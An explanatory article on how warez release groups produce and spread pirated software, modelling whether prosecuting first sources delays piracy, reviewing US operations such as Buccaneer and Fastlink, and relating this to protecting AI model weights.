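# Prosecuting the first source of pirated and leaked software, and what it implies for AI model weights

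## How does a pirated program get from its first source to the public?

Software piracy is copying and distributing computer programs without the copyright owner's permission. People mostly download pirated programs from public websites or file-sharing networks, and few know who made the copy. American prosecutors trace most of these copies to the Scene, or warez scene, a closed network of groups that compete to release pirated software, games, films and music first. Since 2001, police in the United States and elsewhere have arrested members of these groups and the insiders who supply them, hoping to stop piracy before the copies spread.

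The same idea now comes up for artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. How far prosecution could protect such a file depends partly on how well it worked for software, and judging that requires knowing how a pirated program spreads.

### The Scene and its groups

The Scene grew out of the bulletin boards of the 1980s, computers that hobbyists dialled into by telephone to swap programs. Users competed to "crack" a program, or remove its copy protection, and to see their copy spread with their name on it. The network moved to topsites in the mid-to-late 1990s, according to *Warez*, a book-length study of the Scene (Eve, 2021). Topsites are private, fast servers on which groups publish and exchange their releases. Public file sharing developed separately, with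 Napster in 1999, and the Scene has tried to avoid it.

A release group obtains a work, removes its protection and releases the first pirated copy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Illegal "warez" organizations and Internet piracy*, a background page on its investigations, describes a fairly regular hierarchy: one leader, three council members or senior staff who run daily business, 10 to 15 staff who do most of the skilled work, and a wider membership that does whatever is needed. Members generally know each other only by nickname. They talk in invitation-only chat channels and route their connections through other machines to hide their location.

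In practice the roles overlap. The former leader of one well-known group, DrinkOrDie, said in interviews that he had no cracking skills. A senior member of another, Fairlight, carried out every step of a release himself, helped by his job as an editor at a magazine that reviewed video games.

### Five steps to a release

Both examples come from *Release Groups & Digital Copyright Piracy* (Basamanowicz, 2011), which examines 93 court cases from three American police operations between 2001 and 2005. Basamanowicz used these cases and some secondary sources to write a crime script, criminologists' term for a list of the steps an offence requires and who performs each. The five steps are supply, crack, test, package and distribute. The defendants are only the people the police caught, so the cases are a better guide to what each role involves than to how many people fill it. Couriers, who move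 files between servers, may outnumber everyone else in the Scene combined, yet only five of the defendants were mainly couriers.

Suppose a company has finished a new program for engineering design and will start selling it in two weeks.

**Supply.** A supplier gets the original to the group. Suppliers are often employees with access to the final version, who upload it to a private server that the group uses as a drop site. Others break into company servers, buy software with stolen card numbers, or invent a company and ask for a copy. Without a supplier, any member can buy the program once it is on sale, but the group loses its head start. Sixteen of the defendants in the court cases were mainly suppliers. Two others in the records were film critics who passed on their advance review discs, and one of them sold an estimated 117 films to groups before the DVDs came out. Groups reward good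 suppliers and put pressure on idle ones. One supplier received accounts on at least eight servers, while another group threatened to expel a supplier who contributed too little.

**Crack.** The cracker fetches the program from the drop site and disables its copy protection, such as a serial-number check or a dongle (a small hardware key without which the program won't start). To do this, the cracker has to work out from the finished program how the check operates and then alter it. Few people can do this well. Eve regards crackers as nearly irreplaceable and couriers as easy to replace, and Basamanowicz reaches much the same view of crackers from the court records. Those records contain almost nothing about technique, possibly because the courts did not want to publish instructions. A film recorded in a cinema has no copy protection to break, but the group still has to remove the marks that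 investigators could use to identify the cinema.

**Test.** A tester runs the cracked program and sends it back to the cracker if anything fails. Almost anyone can test a game, but for an engineering program the group needs someone who knows the software. One defendant, for example, used design software at work and went looking online for a copy to practise on at home. The group Legends Never Die found him and asked him to test its cracked versions in return for free software and an account on a well-stocked server. Groups take testing seriously because topsites "nuke" a faulty release (mark it as bad or delete it), which hurts the group's standing.

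**Package.** The packager compresses the program, splits it into pieces and names the files according to the Scene's written standards. The packager also adds an information file that identifies the group. Rules from 2010 set the size of each piece at 15 megabytes for a CD and 50 for an ordinary DVD. Small pieces let several couriers upload parts of the same release at once. The packager needs to know the rules but doesn't need special skill or access.

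**Distribute.** The group uploads the finished release to hidden folders on its affiliated topsites. A command sent through a chat channel then opens the folders to each site's other users. Scene members call this the "pre". It completes the first release, meaning the first unauthorised copy to leave its owner's control and reach other distributors. Couriers race to copy the files to further sites. Most sites give them download credit at three to one, so a courier who uploads 100 megabytes may download 300. Group members receive no wage, but they get accounts on the affiliated topsites in exchange for their work.

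The Justice Department says a group can go from the supplier's upload to a finished release in a matter of hours, and that the release then reaches servers around the world within minutes. This estimate comes from the investigating side, and Basamanowicz's thesis cites the same department for it, so the thesis is not a second measurement. The estimate also leaves out the time spent finding a supplier, and an unfamiliar protection scheme could presumably take a cracker much longer. These delays need not matter to a group with a good insider, because it starts well before the sale date. DrinkOrDie put out some releases as much as two weeks early.

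### From topsites to everyone else

Our engineering program is now on the topsites, which the public cannot log in to. There were only a few dozen topsites in the world, according to the journalists' accounts that Basamanowicz draws on. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Piracy Raids Net Arrests* describes a "pyramid of piracy" in which files pass from the topsites to a larger number of private servers and then to ordinary users.

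Files move down to lower-ranked sites largely because of the credit system. A courier with an account on a topsite can download a new release there and earn credit on a lower-ranked site by uploading it before anyone else does. Someone at that site can then do the same one level further down. The program can spread this way without anyone deciding to publish it to the world. At some point, a person with access to both a private server and a public network copies it across, and anyone can then download it.

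Many release groups say they object to this last step. The music group Apocalypse Production Crew told people with access to its releases not to pass them to public file-sharing networks, and the games group RiTUEL wrote in its information files that it wanted neither its files nor its name on any public site. Groups object partly for security, since public attention brings police attention. The objections seem to have had little effect. In 2006 the department said that works reached public networks within hours of arriving on the secure servers. Specialist software, such as engineering programs, tends to take longer than music and films, which are in high demand.

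Copies multiply quickly once a release reaches the public. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the last of the *Star Wars* prequels was available on Elite Torrents, a file-sharing network, more than six hours before its first showing in cinemas, and that users downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the next 24 hours. Some websites also charge for access to releases, and counterfeiters in Asia and Russia have pressed them onto discs and sold them in local markets, often weeks before the genuine product shipped.

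### Why members work without pay

The groups mostly earn nothing from these sales, even though they do the difficult part and risk prison. In *Order in the Warez Scene*, Chandra (2016) looked for an explanation in what the groups wrote. He used 4,412 text extracts from the information files of PC games groups and 2,152 notices in which groups address the rest of the Scene, from a collection covering 1989 to 2010.

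According to Chandra, groups compete for reputation among other groups. A group gains it by being first to release a title, especially on or before the day the title goes on sale, and by releasing copies that work. It loses reputation when a release is faulty or duplicates one that a rival has already issued. If the first version was broken, however, another group may issue a "proper" version and explain in writing what was wrong with the original. Independent boards rank the groups. The information file makes this competition possible by tying each release to a group's name.

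The groups' texts also show that they like hard technical problems, and a more difficult protection scheme attracts more crackers. The groups also say they love software. In many files, they tell users to buy the program if they like it, because they think people should be able to try before they pay.

To explain why the arrangement has lasted, Chandra treats the competition as a common-pool resource, the economist's term for something a community shares and any member can spoil for the rest, like a fishery. A group that steals a rival's work, floods the servers with junk or sells its releases may gain in the short run, but it makes winning worth less for everybody. So the groups police each other. In 1996 five leading games groups formed the Standards of Piracy Association, issued rules, and banned another group for releasing "nothing but fakes and betas". The Scene's rules also forbid taking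 money.

The Justice Department names access to a practically unlimited supply of free software, games and films as a primary motive in almost every case, ahead of thrill, fame and profit. Eve rejects this for the upper levels of the Scene, where many couriers have more download credit than they can ever use and still compete for places in the weekly charts. The FBI once went further than the prosecutors and called the groups "big business". That description fits how the groups divide their labour better than it fits their finances.

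None of this evidence about motive is very reliable. Groups write information files to boast to rivals, and a defendant awaiting sentence has every reason to describe himself as curious rather than greedy. One Fairlight-linked cracker told the court that he enjoyed the intellectual challenge and the company of like-minded people. This may well be true, but he would probably have said it even if it weren't. Reputation still seems a good explanation for crackers and couriers, whose work makes little sense otherwise, but a weaker one for testers and suppliers. The tester from Legends Never Die wanted the software, and the film critics wanted money.

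### Where enforcement acts on the chain

Source enforcement means investigating and prosecuting the suppliers, leakers, hackers and release groups who make the first release possible. Downstream suppression means acting against copies already in circulation, such as by sending takedown notices to hosting companies, seizing websites, and ordering internet providers to block sites. The table shows where each fits along the route that the engineering program took. For the five steps, the middle column follows Basamanowicz, who asked whether outsiders could notice each one.

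| Point on the chain | What outsiders can see | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Hacking and fraud leave traces; a leak by an employee shows less; a shop purchase shows nothing | Source enforcement |
| Crack, test, package | Practically nothing | Source enforcement, if investigators can get inside the group |
| Distribution through topsites | Some of it, if investigators or informants have access to a server | Source enforcement against the groups that publish there |
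| Public networks and websites | Nearly everything | Downstream suppression |

A topsite is hard to classify as source or distribution because it is both where a first release happens and where distribution begins. In the operations that Basamanowicz studied, investigators reached release groups through the distribution step, and in one operation they ran their own servers to attract the groups. This counts as source enforcement because the groups were the target. The action against Elite Torrents was downstream, although federal agents carried it out, because the network passed on copies of works and was open to a much wider group of users.

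The case for source enforcement assumes that most pirated works come from release groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Defendants Sentenced to Prison in Federal Online Piracy Crackdown* (2006) calls these groups "the original sources for a majority of the pirated works" that people download, and the department's statement on another operation, Site Down, uses nearly the same wording. The department's background page says that some 8 to 10 large groups supply most of the pirated software, games and films online. Goldman (2004), in *Warez Trading*, quotes the head of the department's computer crime section as saying that this is "generally agreed".

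Prosecutors made this claim while announcing arrests of the people it describes. The background page calls its figure an estimate and gives no method. Academic work adds less support than it seems to, because Basamanowicz takes the 8-to-10 figure from the department, and Chandra says that most pirated software originates in the Scene but gives no count. *'Pirate' Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021), from the piracy news site TorrentFreak, offers some outside support, but it describes Scene members as the source of many, rather than most, pirated films and television programmes. A researcher could test the claim by counting how many copies on the public networks carry a group's name, since a release usually keeps that name in its file name as it spreads.

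## Why might stopping the first release work better than chasing copies?

Anyone who downloads a pirated program can pass it on, so a single copy in the right place can eventually supply everybody. Even if a company removes 999 of 1,000 copies, people can rebuild the supply from the last one. Stopping the first release leaves no copies to remove, which is the main argument for source enforcement. The argument is much stronger when only a few people can make a first release.

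### One copy is enough

Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues set out the reasoning in 2002 in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" for all the networks and methods that people use to share digital works, including discs that friends copy for each other. They assumed that some users will always get hold of a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. If all three assumptions hold, a work that enters the darknet at one point will reach most of the people who want it.

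Once many copies of a program are online, takedowns are unlikely to remove them all. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and a takedown campaign has a 99% chance of removing each one. The chance that it removes them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. On average ten copies survive, and people can make new copies from any one of them.

A campaign can still be useful if some copies remain, because people have to find them. Biddle and colleagues listed five things that a sharing network needs: a way to add new works, a way to deliver them to users, devices to play or run them, storage, and search. They thought search was the only one that legal action could disable. Napster, for example, kept a central index of its users' files. Courts ordered it to block certain searches and later to police its network for all copyrighted works, and users left as the index shrank.

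Biddle and colleagues expected every protection scheme to leak, either because an expert would break it or because someone would copy the work before the owner applied the protection, so they were not recommending source enforcement. Source enforcement makes sense only if they were right that one copy can supply everyone but wrong that some copy will always get out. Most of the disagreement about whether arrests can work is about the second claim.

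One leaked copy is enough to supply everyone only if the circles of people who share it are connected. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that if people share only within small, isolated circles, a leak stays in its circle and even weak copy protection works well. The Scene's couriers connect these circles very efficiently. Anything that slowed the couriers would make a single leak less damaging, so suppressing copies downstream could, in principle, make enforcement against the source less urgent.

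The paper also covers only works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. It excludes military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold, and the weights of an unpublished AI model seem closer to such secrets than to a computer game.

Source enforcement is also limited because police usually arrest a group after it has released many titles. The arrest doesn't remove those titles from circulation, since other people already have the files on their computers and can share them without the group. At most, it prevents the group from releasing more titles.

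### Every remaining source counts

The one-copy argument also implies that police may achieve very little by arresting some groups if even one survives, because that group could still supply everyone.

Suppose n groups independently try to obtain a new title, each with probability p of succeeding. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and there are 20 groups, the chance that somebody releases the title is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9%. If police shut down ten of them, it is still 97.2%. With only two groups, the chance is 51%, and shutting down one lowers it to 30%.

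Ten successful investigations in the crowded case lower the chance of a release by less than three percentage points, while one in the sparse case lowers it by 21. At this value of p, police would have to shut down all but one group to bring the chance below half.

The U.S. Department of Justice's estimate of 8 to 10 large groups falls between these cases. With the same 30% chance per group, a title would have a 94% chance of being released if there were eight groups and a 76% chance if there were four. Going from eight groups to four would be a real improvement, but about three in four titles would still get out.

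An owner can also try to lower p, for example by giving fewer people early access, but this has the same problem. If all 20 groups stay active and the owner halves each one's chance to 15%, the chance of a release is still 96%.

### What a delay is worth

A release in the first hour and a release a year later count as the same failure in these percentages, although they are very different to the owner. The model can account for timing by using a rate instead of a fixed chance. If each group releases a given title at an average rate λ, then n groups together release it at a rate nλ, and the mean wait for the first release is 1/(nλ). Halving the number of groups therefore doubles the mean wait, whatever the starting number.

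To connect the two versions, suppose each group has a 30% chance of releasing a title within four weeks of the day it goes on sale. That makes λ about 0.09 per week, since e^(−4λ) has to equal 0.7. The first release then takes about four days on average with twenty groups, eight days with ten, 5.6 weeks with two, and 11.2 weeks with one. Halving the number of groups doubles the wait, which adds about four days when there are twenty groups and more than five weeks when there are two.

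How much money a delay saves depends on how quickly sales fall after launch, and there is evidence on this for films and games.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy on Box Office Revenue* (Ma, Montgomery and colleagues, 2014) used data from a file-sharing site to compare films that leaked before they reached cinemas with films whose pirated copies appeared afterwards. It estimated that a leak before release lowered a film's box-office revenue by 19.1% on average, compared with piracy after release.

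This is the right comparison for judging a delay, because pirates copied the films in both groups, only at different times. It doesn't give the total cost of piracy. The main worry is that early leaks aren't random. For instance, if fans are keenest to steal the most popular films, the raw comparison would make early leaks look less harmful than they are. The estimate therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusts for such differences.

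Early copies may also help a film if people who watch them recommend it. The 19.1% is a net figure, so it already subtracts any sales gained this way. In *The Dual Impact of Movie Piracy on Box-Office Revenue*, Smith describes a later attempt to measure lost sales and this word-of-mouth effect separately, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers hidden stages from observable data.

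For games, the best evidence concerns Denuvo, copy protection that crackers have found unusually hard to break. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he found that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% on average in each week that followed.

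A game's lifetime revenue loss depends on when it is cracked. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports Volckmann's estimates of that loss as about 20% for a crack in the release week, 5% for one after six weeks and close to zero for one after twelve. The weekly and lifetime figures are consistent if games earn most of their money early. If a crack at six weeks reduces later sales by 19% but total revenue by only 5%, roughly a quarter of the revenue was still to come when the crack appeared.

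Volckmann also checked whether crackers favoured particular kinds of game. If they broke the most popular games first, comparing early and late cracks would partly mean comparing popular and unpopular games. He found that neither price nor user ratings explained why crackers broke some games sooner than others, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. That makes the comparison more believable, although reviews and player counts are still only a substitute for sales data. Press accounts summarise the average loss differently, with heise giving a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

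Volckmann studied copy protection rather than policing, but a publisher should gain about as much from a six-week delay whichever of the two causes it. The last column of the table therefore combines his estimates with the waiting times above. It is an average over the possible waits, calculated on the assumption that the loss is 20% for a crack on launch day and halves with every three weeks of delay, which fits his figures closely.

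| Active groups | Chance of a release within four weeks | Mean wait | Expected loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 4 days | 18% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 8 days | 16% |
| 2 | 51% | 5.6 weeks | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 11.2 weeks | 6% |

The rates are invented, so only the pattern matters. Cutting the number of groups from 20 to ten saves the publisher about two percentage points of revenue, even though the title almost certainly still leaks within the month. Cutting it from two to one saves about three points and takes one investigation instead of ten.

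This calculation suits products that sell mostly at launch, but an engineering program may sell steadily for years. If it sells evenly for three years and loses 19% of its sales once a crack is out, delaying the crack by six weeks saves less than 1% of its revenue. By Volckmann's estimates, the same delay saves about 15% of a game's revenue. Source enforcement that only delays pirated releases should matter much more to game and film companies than to most makers of professional software.

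### Where the simple model breaks

In the model, groups are equal, independent and fixed in number. Real groups are none of these, and some of the resulting errors push the model's estimate too high while others push it too low.

Groups differ in ability, so the effect of an arrest depends on which group is arrested. The mean wait for a first release is one divided by the sum of the groups' individual rates. If one excellent group releases at a rate of 0.5 a week and nine weak ones at 0.02 each, the mean wait is about a week and a half. Arresting a weak group adds a few hours, while arresting the excellent one raises the wait to about five and a half weeks. Police who count arrests can therefore mistake a trivial operation for an important one, or the reverse.

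Denuvo is close to this extreme. Breaking it takes skill, patience and a lot of free time, which Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* calls "not an easy combination to come by". By 2026 a cracker called voices38 was reportedly the only known person still removing Denuvo completely from newer games (Maruccia, *Denuvo may have reached the end*). In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). This is a civil lawsuit rather than a prosecution, but the same logic applies, and the model predicts that stopping such a person would have a large effect.

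**Groups share suppliers.** Suppose 20 groups all depend on one employee, who has a 30% chance of getting a title out. The chance of a release is then 30%, rather than the 99.9% it would be if each group had its own independent source with the same chance. Arresting the employee stops all 20 groups, while arresting ten of the groups leaves the chance at 30%, because the employee can still supply the other ten. A topsite that many groups use is also a shared point of failure, although the groups can replace a server more easily than an insider.

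**Techniques for breaking protection spread.** Biddle and colleagues used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for protection that fails on every copy once someone defeats it on one. DVD protection failed this way. The code that defeated it circulated on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although American law made developing it a crime. Once the code had spread, arresting one person who knew the method did little to reduce the number who could use it.

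Something similar happened to Denuvo in 2026, when crackers began to use a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to feed Denuvo false information so that a pirated game passes its checks. This takes far less work than finding and removing the checks inside each game. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* describes pirated copies that appeared within hours of a game's launch, where pirates had previously waited weeks. In the model's terms, λ rose for everyone who learned the method, and a large enough rise can cancel the effect of removing several groups. The bypass is worse than a full crack because users have to switch off important Windows security features, so the delay before a full crack may still have some value.

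**A runner-up can step in.** Groups lose reputation for releasing duplicates, so a group that is beaten to a release usually has little reason to publish its own version. The release record therefore doesn't show how many groups could have supplied a title. Suppose an arrested group had been first to release a third of all games. If its nearest rival was usually a day behind, the arrest would delay pirated copies of those games by about a day without preventing any of them.

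New groups and crackers can replace those lost to enforcement. If police cut 20 groups to ten and one new group forms each month, there will be 20 again in ten months. The number of releases did recover after the 2020 raids, according to TorrentFreak. Recovery should be slowest after the loss of a cracker and quickest after the loss of a courier. In the Denuvo case, InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that pirates had depended almost entirely on voices38 until another cracker, 0xZeOn, came back in early September with a crack of *Far Cry 5*. That was before news of the lawsuit, so 0xZeOn was not replacing someone lost to enforcement. But a field that seems to have only one capable cracker may have others who are inactive.

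**Survivors may grow cautious.** This would help the police. If ten of 20 groups disappear and the other ten work at half their former speed, the total rate falls to a quarter. The mean wait rises from four days to about 16, and the chance of a release within four weeks drops to 83%. In late September 2026, the group DenuvOwO, which had produced many of the hypervisor bypasses, announced that it was closing after Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, went to court for information that would identify voices38, according to Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. The legal action may have stopped a group that it did not name. However, the announcement is only days old, and groups can reopen under another name. Survivors who hide better are also harder to catch next time.

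### What the later evidence can test

Testing the argument requires knowing when each title went on sale and when the first pirated copy appeared. A simple count of pirated releases can mislead because it gives a late crack the same weight as one on launch day. Most of the games in the burst of cracks that InternetUA describes were not new, and one dated from 2023. By Volckmann's estimates, such late cracks cost the publishers almost nothing.

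With the right data, the argument makes several predictions about what should follow a raid:

- Where many groups are active, nearly all popular titles should still leak, but somewhat later than before. If the delay doesn't change either, the raid probably missed the groups that mattered or others replaced them very quickly.
- The effect should be larger for works that few people can obtain or crack, such as heavily protected games and films before their release, than for discs that anyone can buy and copy.
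- Arresting a supplier or closing a topsite that serves many groups should reduce releases more than arresting the same number of people within one group.
- Releases by groups that police never touched show how the survivors reacted. A fall suggests caution, while a rise suggests that runners-up and newcomers have taken over the missing groups' titles.
- Any gain should fade as replacements arrive, and it should fade more slowly if the police caught crackers or well-placed insiders than if they mostly caught couriers.
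- If the public networks really do depend on the Scene, a delay at the source should appear on all of them at about the same time. If pirated copies keep arriving there on schedule while the Scene is quiet, they are coming from somewhere else.

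## How did police reach the release groups, and what sentences followed?

Until 1997, American prosecutors could do little about people who copied software without making money from it. In 1994, David LaMacchia, a student who ran a bulletin board where users exchanged copyrighted programs, became the first person to face criminal charges for this kind of trading, according to Goldman. Criminal copyright infringement then required commercial advantage or private financial gain, which LaMacchia did not seek, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud instead. The judge dismissed the case because the Supreme Court had already ruled that nobody can take a copyrighted work by fraud. The judge added that large-scale copying should probably be a crime even without a commercial motive, but that only Congress could make it one.

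### The law that prosecutors used

Congress did so with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997. The act widened the definition of financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted works, so swapping one pirated program for another now counts. It also made it an offence, even without gain, to wilfully copy or distribute works with a total retail value above $1,000 within 180 days. For at least ten copies worth more than $2,500 in total, a first offender faces up to five years in prison if they acted for gain and up to three if they did not. Smaller offences carry up to one year.

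The wider definition of gain closely fits the Scene. In a case against the group Pirates With Attitude, a defendant argued that the trading was noncommercial because nobody paid to download. A federal appeals court disagreed and called it barter, because members worked for the group in return for access to commercial software. The topsite accounts that groups give members instead of wages therefore help prosecutors seek the longer maximum sentence.

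Retail value matters a great deal under this law, but it is hard to measure. In the Pirates With Attitude case, the government claimed more than $10 million, while the court put it at $1,424,640. Goldman thought even the court's figure relied on questionable estimates. He also objected to the $1,000 threshold, which equals $5.56 of copying a day. At least 35 million Americans were downloading from file-sharing networks in 2003, and he thought the act had made most of the country criminals. He accepted that prosecutors would almost never charge an ordinary downloader, but he argued that the law had become unjust and that the average American could no longer respect or comply with it.

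Prosecutors mostly charged members of release groups with conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. The charge suits the way these groups divide their work, because it covers members who don't distribute files themselves. A tester may never send a pirated file to anyone outside the group, but he can be charged because he agreed to help with releases. Conspiracy to infringe copyright carries up to five years in prison.

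In 2005 the Family Entertainment and Copyright Act added an offence for works that are not yet on sale. It covers anyone who puts such a work on a computer network open to the public, if they knew or should have known that the owner planned to sell it. The offence has no minimum value, which avoids arguments about the price of a program that has no price yet. The maximum sentence for a first offence is three years in prison, or five if the purpose was gain. The public can't log in to a topsite, so the offence seems to fit the person who copies a release onto a public network better than the group that made it.

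### Connecting a nickname to a person

The new law didn't help prosecutors prove who was behind a nickname. A defendant can say that someone else used his password. An internet address identifies only a connection, so prosecutors still have to show who was using it at the time. The suspect may have encrypted or wiped his computer, and there are rarely eyewitnesses. Goldman thought the best evidence came from servers that investigators had infiltrated or ran themselves.

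Prosecutors avoided the problem in their first convictions by pursuing minor offenders. In May 1999 members of Congress complained that the act had produced no convictions in 18 months. Three months later Jeffrey Levy, a university student who traded music, films and software on a small scale, became the first person convicted under it. He received two years' probation. Goldman suspected that prosecutors chose him because he was easy to catch.

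To investigate a release group called Fastlane, the FBI secretly set up a site named Super Dimensional Fortress Macros and let the group use it. Between January and September 2000, users uploaded 697 gigabytes and downloaded 1.9 terabytes, about 2.7 times as much. That is close to the three-to-one download credit that most topsites give for uploads. Prosecutors charged nine members. Eight pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the ninth. Three went to prison for five to 30 months, and the rest received probation.

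For nine months the FBI ran a working pirate server, and the files that users downloaded from it could spread like any others. Investigators can't easily avoid this drawback, because a server that nobody can download from won't attract a release group.

### Operation Buccaneer

On 11 December 2001, police in several countries searched homes and workplaces in three simultaneous operations. They carried out about 100 search warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Law Enforcement Targets International Internet Piracy Syndicates* (2001). The table combines the department's account of the searches with the results Goldman had collected by early 2004.

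| Operation | Way in | Searches | Known results by early 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buccaneer | Customs agents working undercover for over a year | 58 warrants in the US and abroad | 19 defendants sentenced, 11 of them to prison |
| Bandwidth | A pirate server that investigators set up and monitored during a two-year operation | Over 30 warrants in the US and Canada | At least 19 guilty pleas; at least five sentences, all probation |
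| Digital Piratez | FBI agents who infiltrated several groups over a year | Nine warrants and three searches by consent | Five publicised convictions |

The difference between Buccaneer and Bandwidth may come partly from their methods. More than 200 people took part in the copying that Bandwidth investigated, and its server handled over 100,000 files. Anyone who logged in to the server could be caught, and many of those people may have been minor members, whereas Buccaneer targeted the leaders of particular groups. This comparison is tentative because only a few Bandwidth defendants had been sentenced by then.

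Buccaneer's main target was DrinkOrDie, the group that had released Windows 95 two weeks early. Its members encrypted their email and kept their files on servers that checked both a user's password and internet address. Customs agents nevertheless investigated the group undercover for 14 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, although the department's announcements don't explain how the first agent got in.

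Encryption was also little use once members began to cooperate. Christopher Tresco, a DrinkOrDie member and systems administrator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in an interview after his conviction that other members had given the government their passphrases, which allowed investigators to read the group's email.

The operation caught several people whom the group would have found hard to replace, including Sabuj Pattanayek, its top cracker, and Nathan Hunt, its leading supplier. Hunt provided more than 120 programs between November 2000 and October 2001. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in another member's case that the group cracked and distributed more than 270 titles in the same twelve months. If the group released everything Hunt sent, he supplied roughly two-fifths of its output.

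Buccaneer also reached people in the games group Razor1911, the software group RiSCISO and several courier groups, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Buccaneer* (2002). DrinkOrDie's importance is less certain. The department called it one of the oldest and largest piracy groups on the internet, but a Wired News journalist cited by Goldman dismissed it as "small potatoes" two days after the raids.

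John Sankus, the co-leader who managed the group day to day, received 46 months in prison in May 2002. Barry Erickson, an engineer at the security company Symantec who supplied the company's software before it went on sale, received 33 months. These were the longest sentences for organised internet piracy at the time. At the lower end, a tester named David Russo received 13 months and a $6,000 fine.

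People spent less time in prison than the announced terms suggest. Of the 11 Buccaneer defendants sentenced to prison by November 2003, at least ten later had their sentences reduced for cooperating, according to Goldman. Another eight received only probation. Across piracy cases of the period, Goldman counted over 80 convictions under the 1997 act or related charges. Only 20 of those defendants went to jail, with initial terms that averaged 25.7 months.

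Trials were very rare. Goldman knew of only two defendants who went before a jury, one from Fastlane and one from Pirates With Attitude, and both lost. A defendant who pleaded guilty could hope for a shorter sentence. Because so many defendants pleaded guilty, courts seldom tested the government's evidence, including its damage figures.

### Was the damage $5 million or $50 million?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Russo admitted in his plea agreement that DrinkOrDie had caused software companies $2.5 million to $5 million in losses. Many other Buccaneer defendants agreed that the retail value of the infringement fell in the same range. But in its 2007 announcement *Extradited Software Piracy Ringleader Sentenced to 51 Months in Prison*, the department said the group had caused the illegal copying and distribution of more than $50 million worth of works.

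Russo's figure covers losses to software companies, while the department's larger figure also includes films, games and music. The larger figure also seems to cover the group's whole existence, from its founding in Russia in 1993 to the raids. Russo admitted taking part only between November 2000 and October 2001, though the department didn't specify whether the losses in his plea came from that period alone.

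If they did, the range works out to about $9,000 to $18,500 for each of the 270 titles, or 19 to 37 copies of a $500 program. A successful release would have spread much further, so the plea figure can't include all the copying that followed. The $50 million figure presumably includes more of it.

The plea figure was also negotiated. Mark Shumaker and William Fitzgerald, defendants in separate cases, both agreed to a value of $40,000 to $70,000. The match suggests that the two sides in each case chose a band on the scale judges used for sentencing, rather than measuring the damage. A defendant has reason to accept a low band, and prosecutors may accept one to avoid a trial.

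Neither figure is a good estimate of lost sales. Many people who downloaded an expensive program would never have bought it, so the retail value of the copies is probably much higher than the loss. The department did not explain how it calculated its $50 million figure, and its statements were inconsistent. In the same announcement, an assistant attorney general described the leader's crime as the theft of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" of material.

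### The extradition of Hew Griffiths

The leader in that announcement was Hew Griffiths, a British national who lived in Bateau Bay, Australia. He had long helped lead DrinkOrDie and had told an online news site in 1999 that he would never be caught. The United States asked Australia to extradite him, and he spent nearly three years in detention there while he fought the request in court. He arrived in the United States in February 2007, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in April, and was sentenced in June to 51 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice called his extradition one of the first ever for an intellectual property offence.

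Griffiths had done all this from his home in Australia. In *Extraterritorial offending, extradition, and Australia’s case against Hew Griffiths* (2022), the criminologists Kennedy and Warren argue that the broad wording of Australian law and the American decision to charge conspiracy together favoured his extradition to the United States. A conspiracy charge concerns an agreement with other people, and many of the people who worked with Griffiths were in the United States. Prosecutors could therefore present his conduct as partly American.

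Kennedy and Warren also object to Australia's bail rules for extradition. Australian law normally presumes that a defendant can have bail before trial, but it removes this presumption for people who face extradition. They argue that this makes it harder for a person in custody to fight the extradition and prepare for the foreign trial. It also penalizes contesting the request, since every appeal can mean more time in detention. They add that the United Nations Human Rights Committee's findings have had little direct effect on such cases.

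American officials answered that copyright theft is ordinary theft and that distance should not protect the thief. U.S. Attorney Chuck Rosenberg said that people who steal intellectual property from the other side of the world "are on notice that we can and will reach them". The Justice Department also stressed the American victims, which included Microsoft, Adobe and small companies that depended on one or two products.

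This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought Griffiths should not face trial at all, but it doesn't explain why the trial had to be in the United States. Britain and Finland had already convicted five people in related cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so American investigators could share their evidence and leave the prosecution to the suspect's own country. The number of foreign nationals convicted overseas later reached 11. Prosecutors may have wanted Griffiths in Virginia because he was a leader and because the other defendants' cases were there. They probably also wanted to deter others, given how much they publicized the distance he had travelled.

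### Fastlink and Site Down

The FBI led the next wave, Operation Fastlink, which the Justice Department announced in April 2004. It combined several undercover investigations, the largest of which, Operation Higher Education, lasted 18 months and involved 12 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S. Convictions in Largest Ever Multinational Investigation of Internet Piracy* (2005) reports searches and seizures against more than 70 high-level targets. The targeted groups included Fairlight and Kalisto, which specialised in games. Fastlink also targeted the music piracy group Apocalypse Production Crew.

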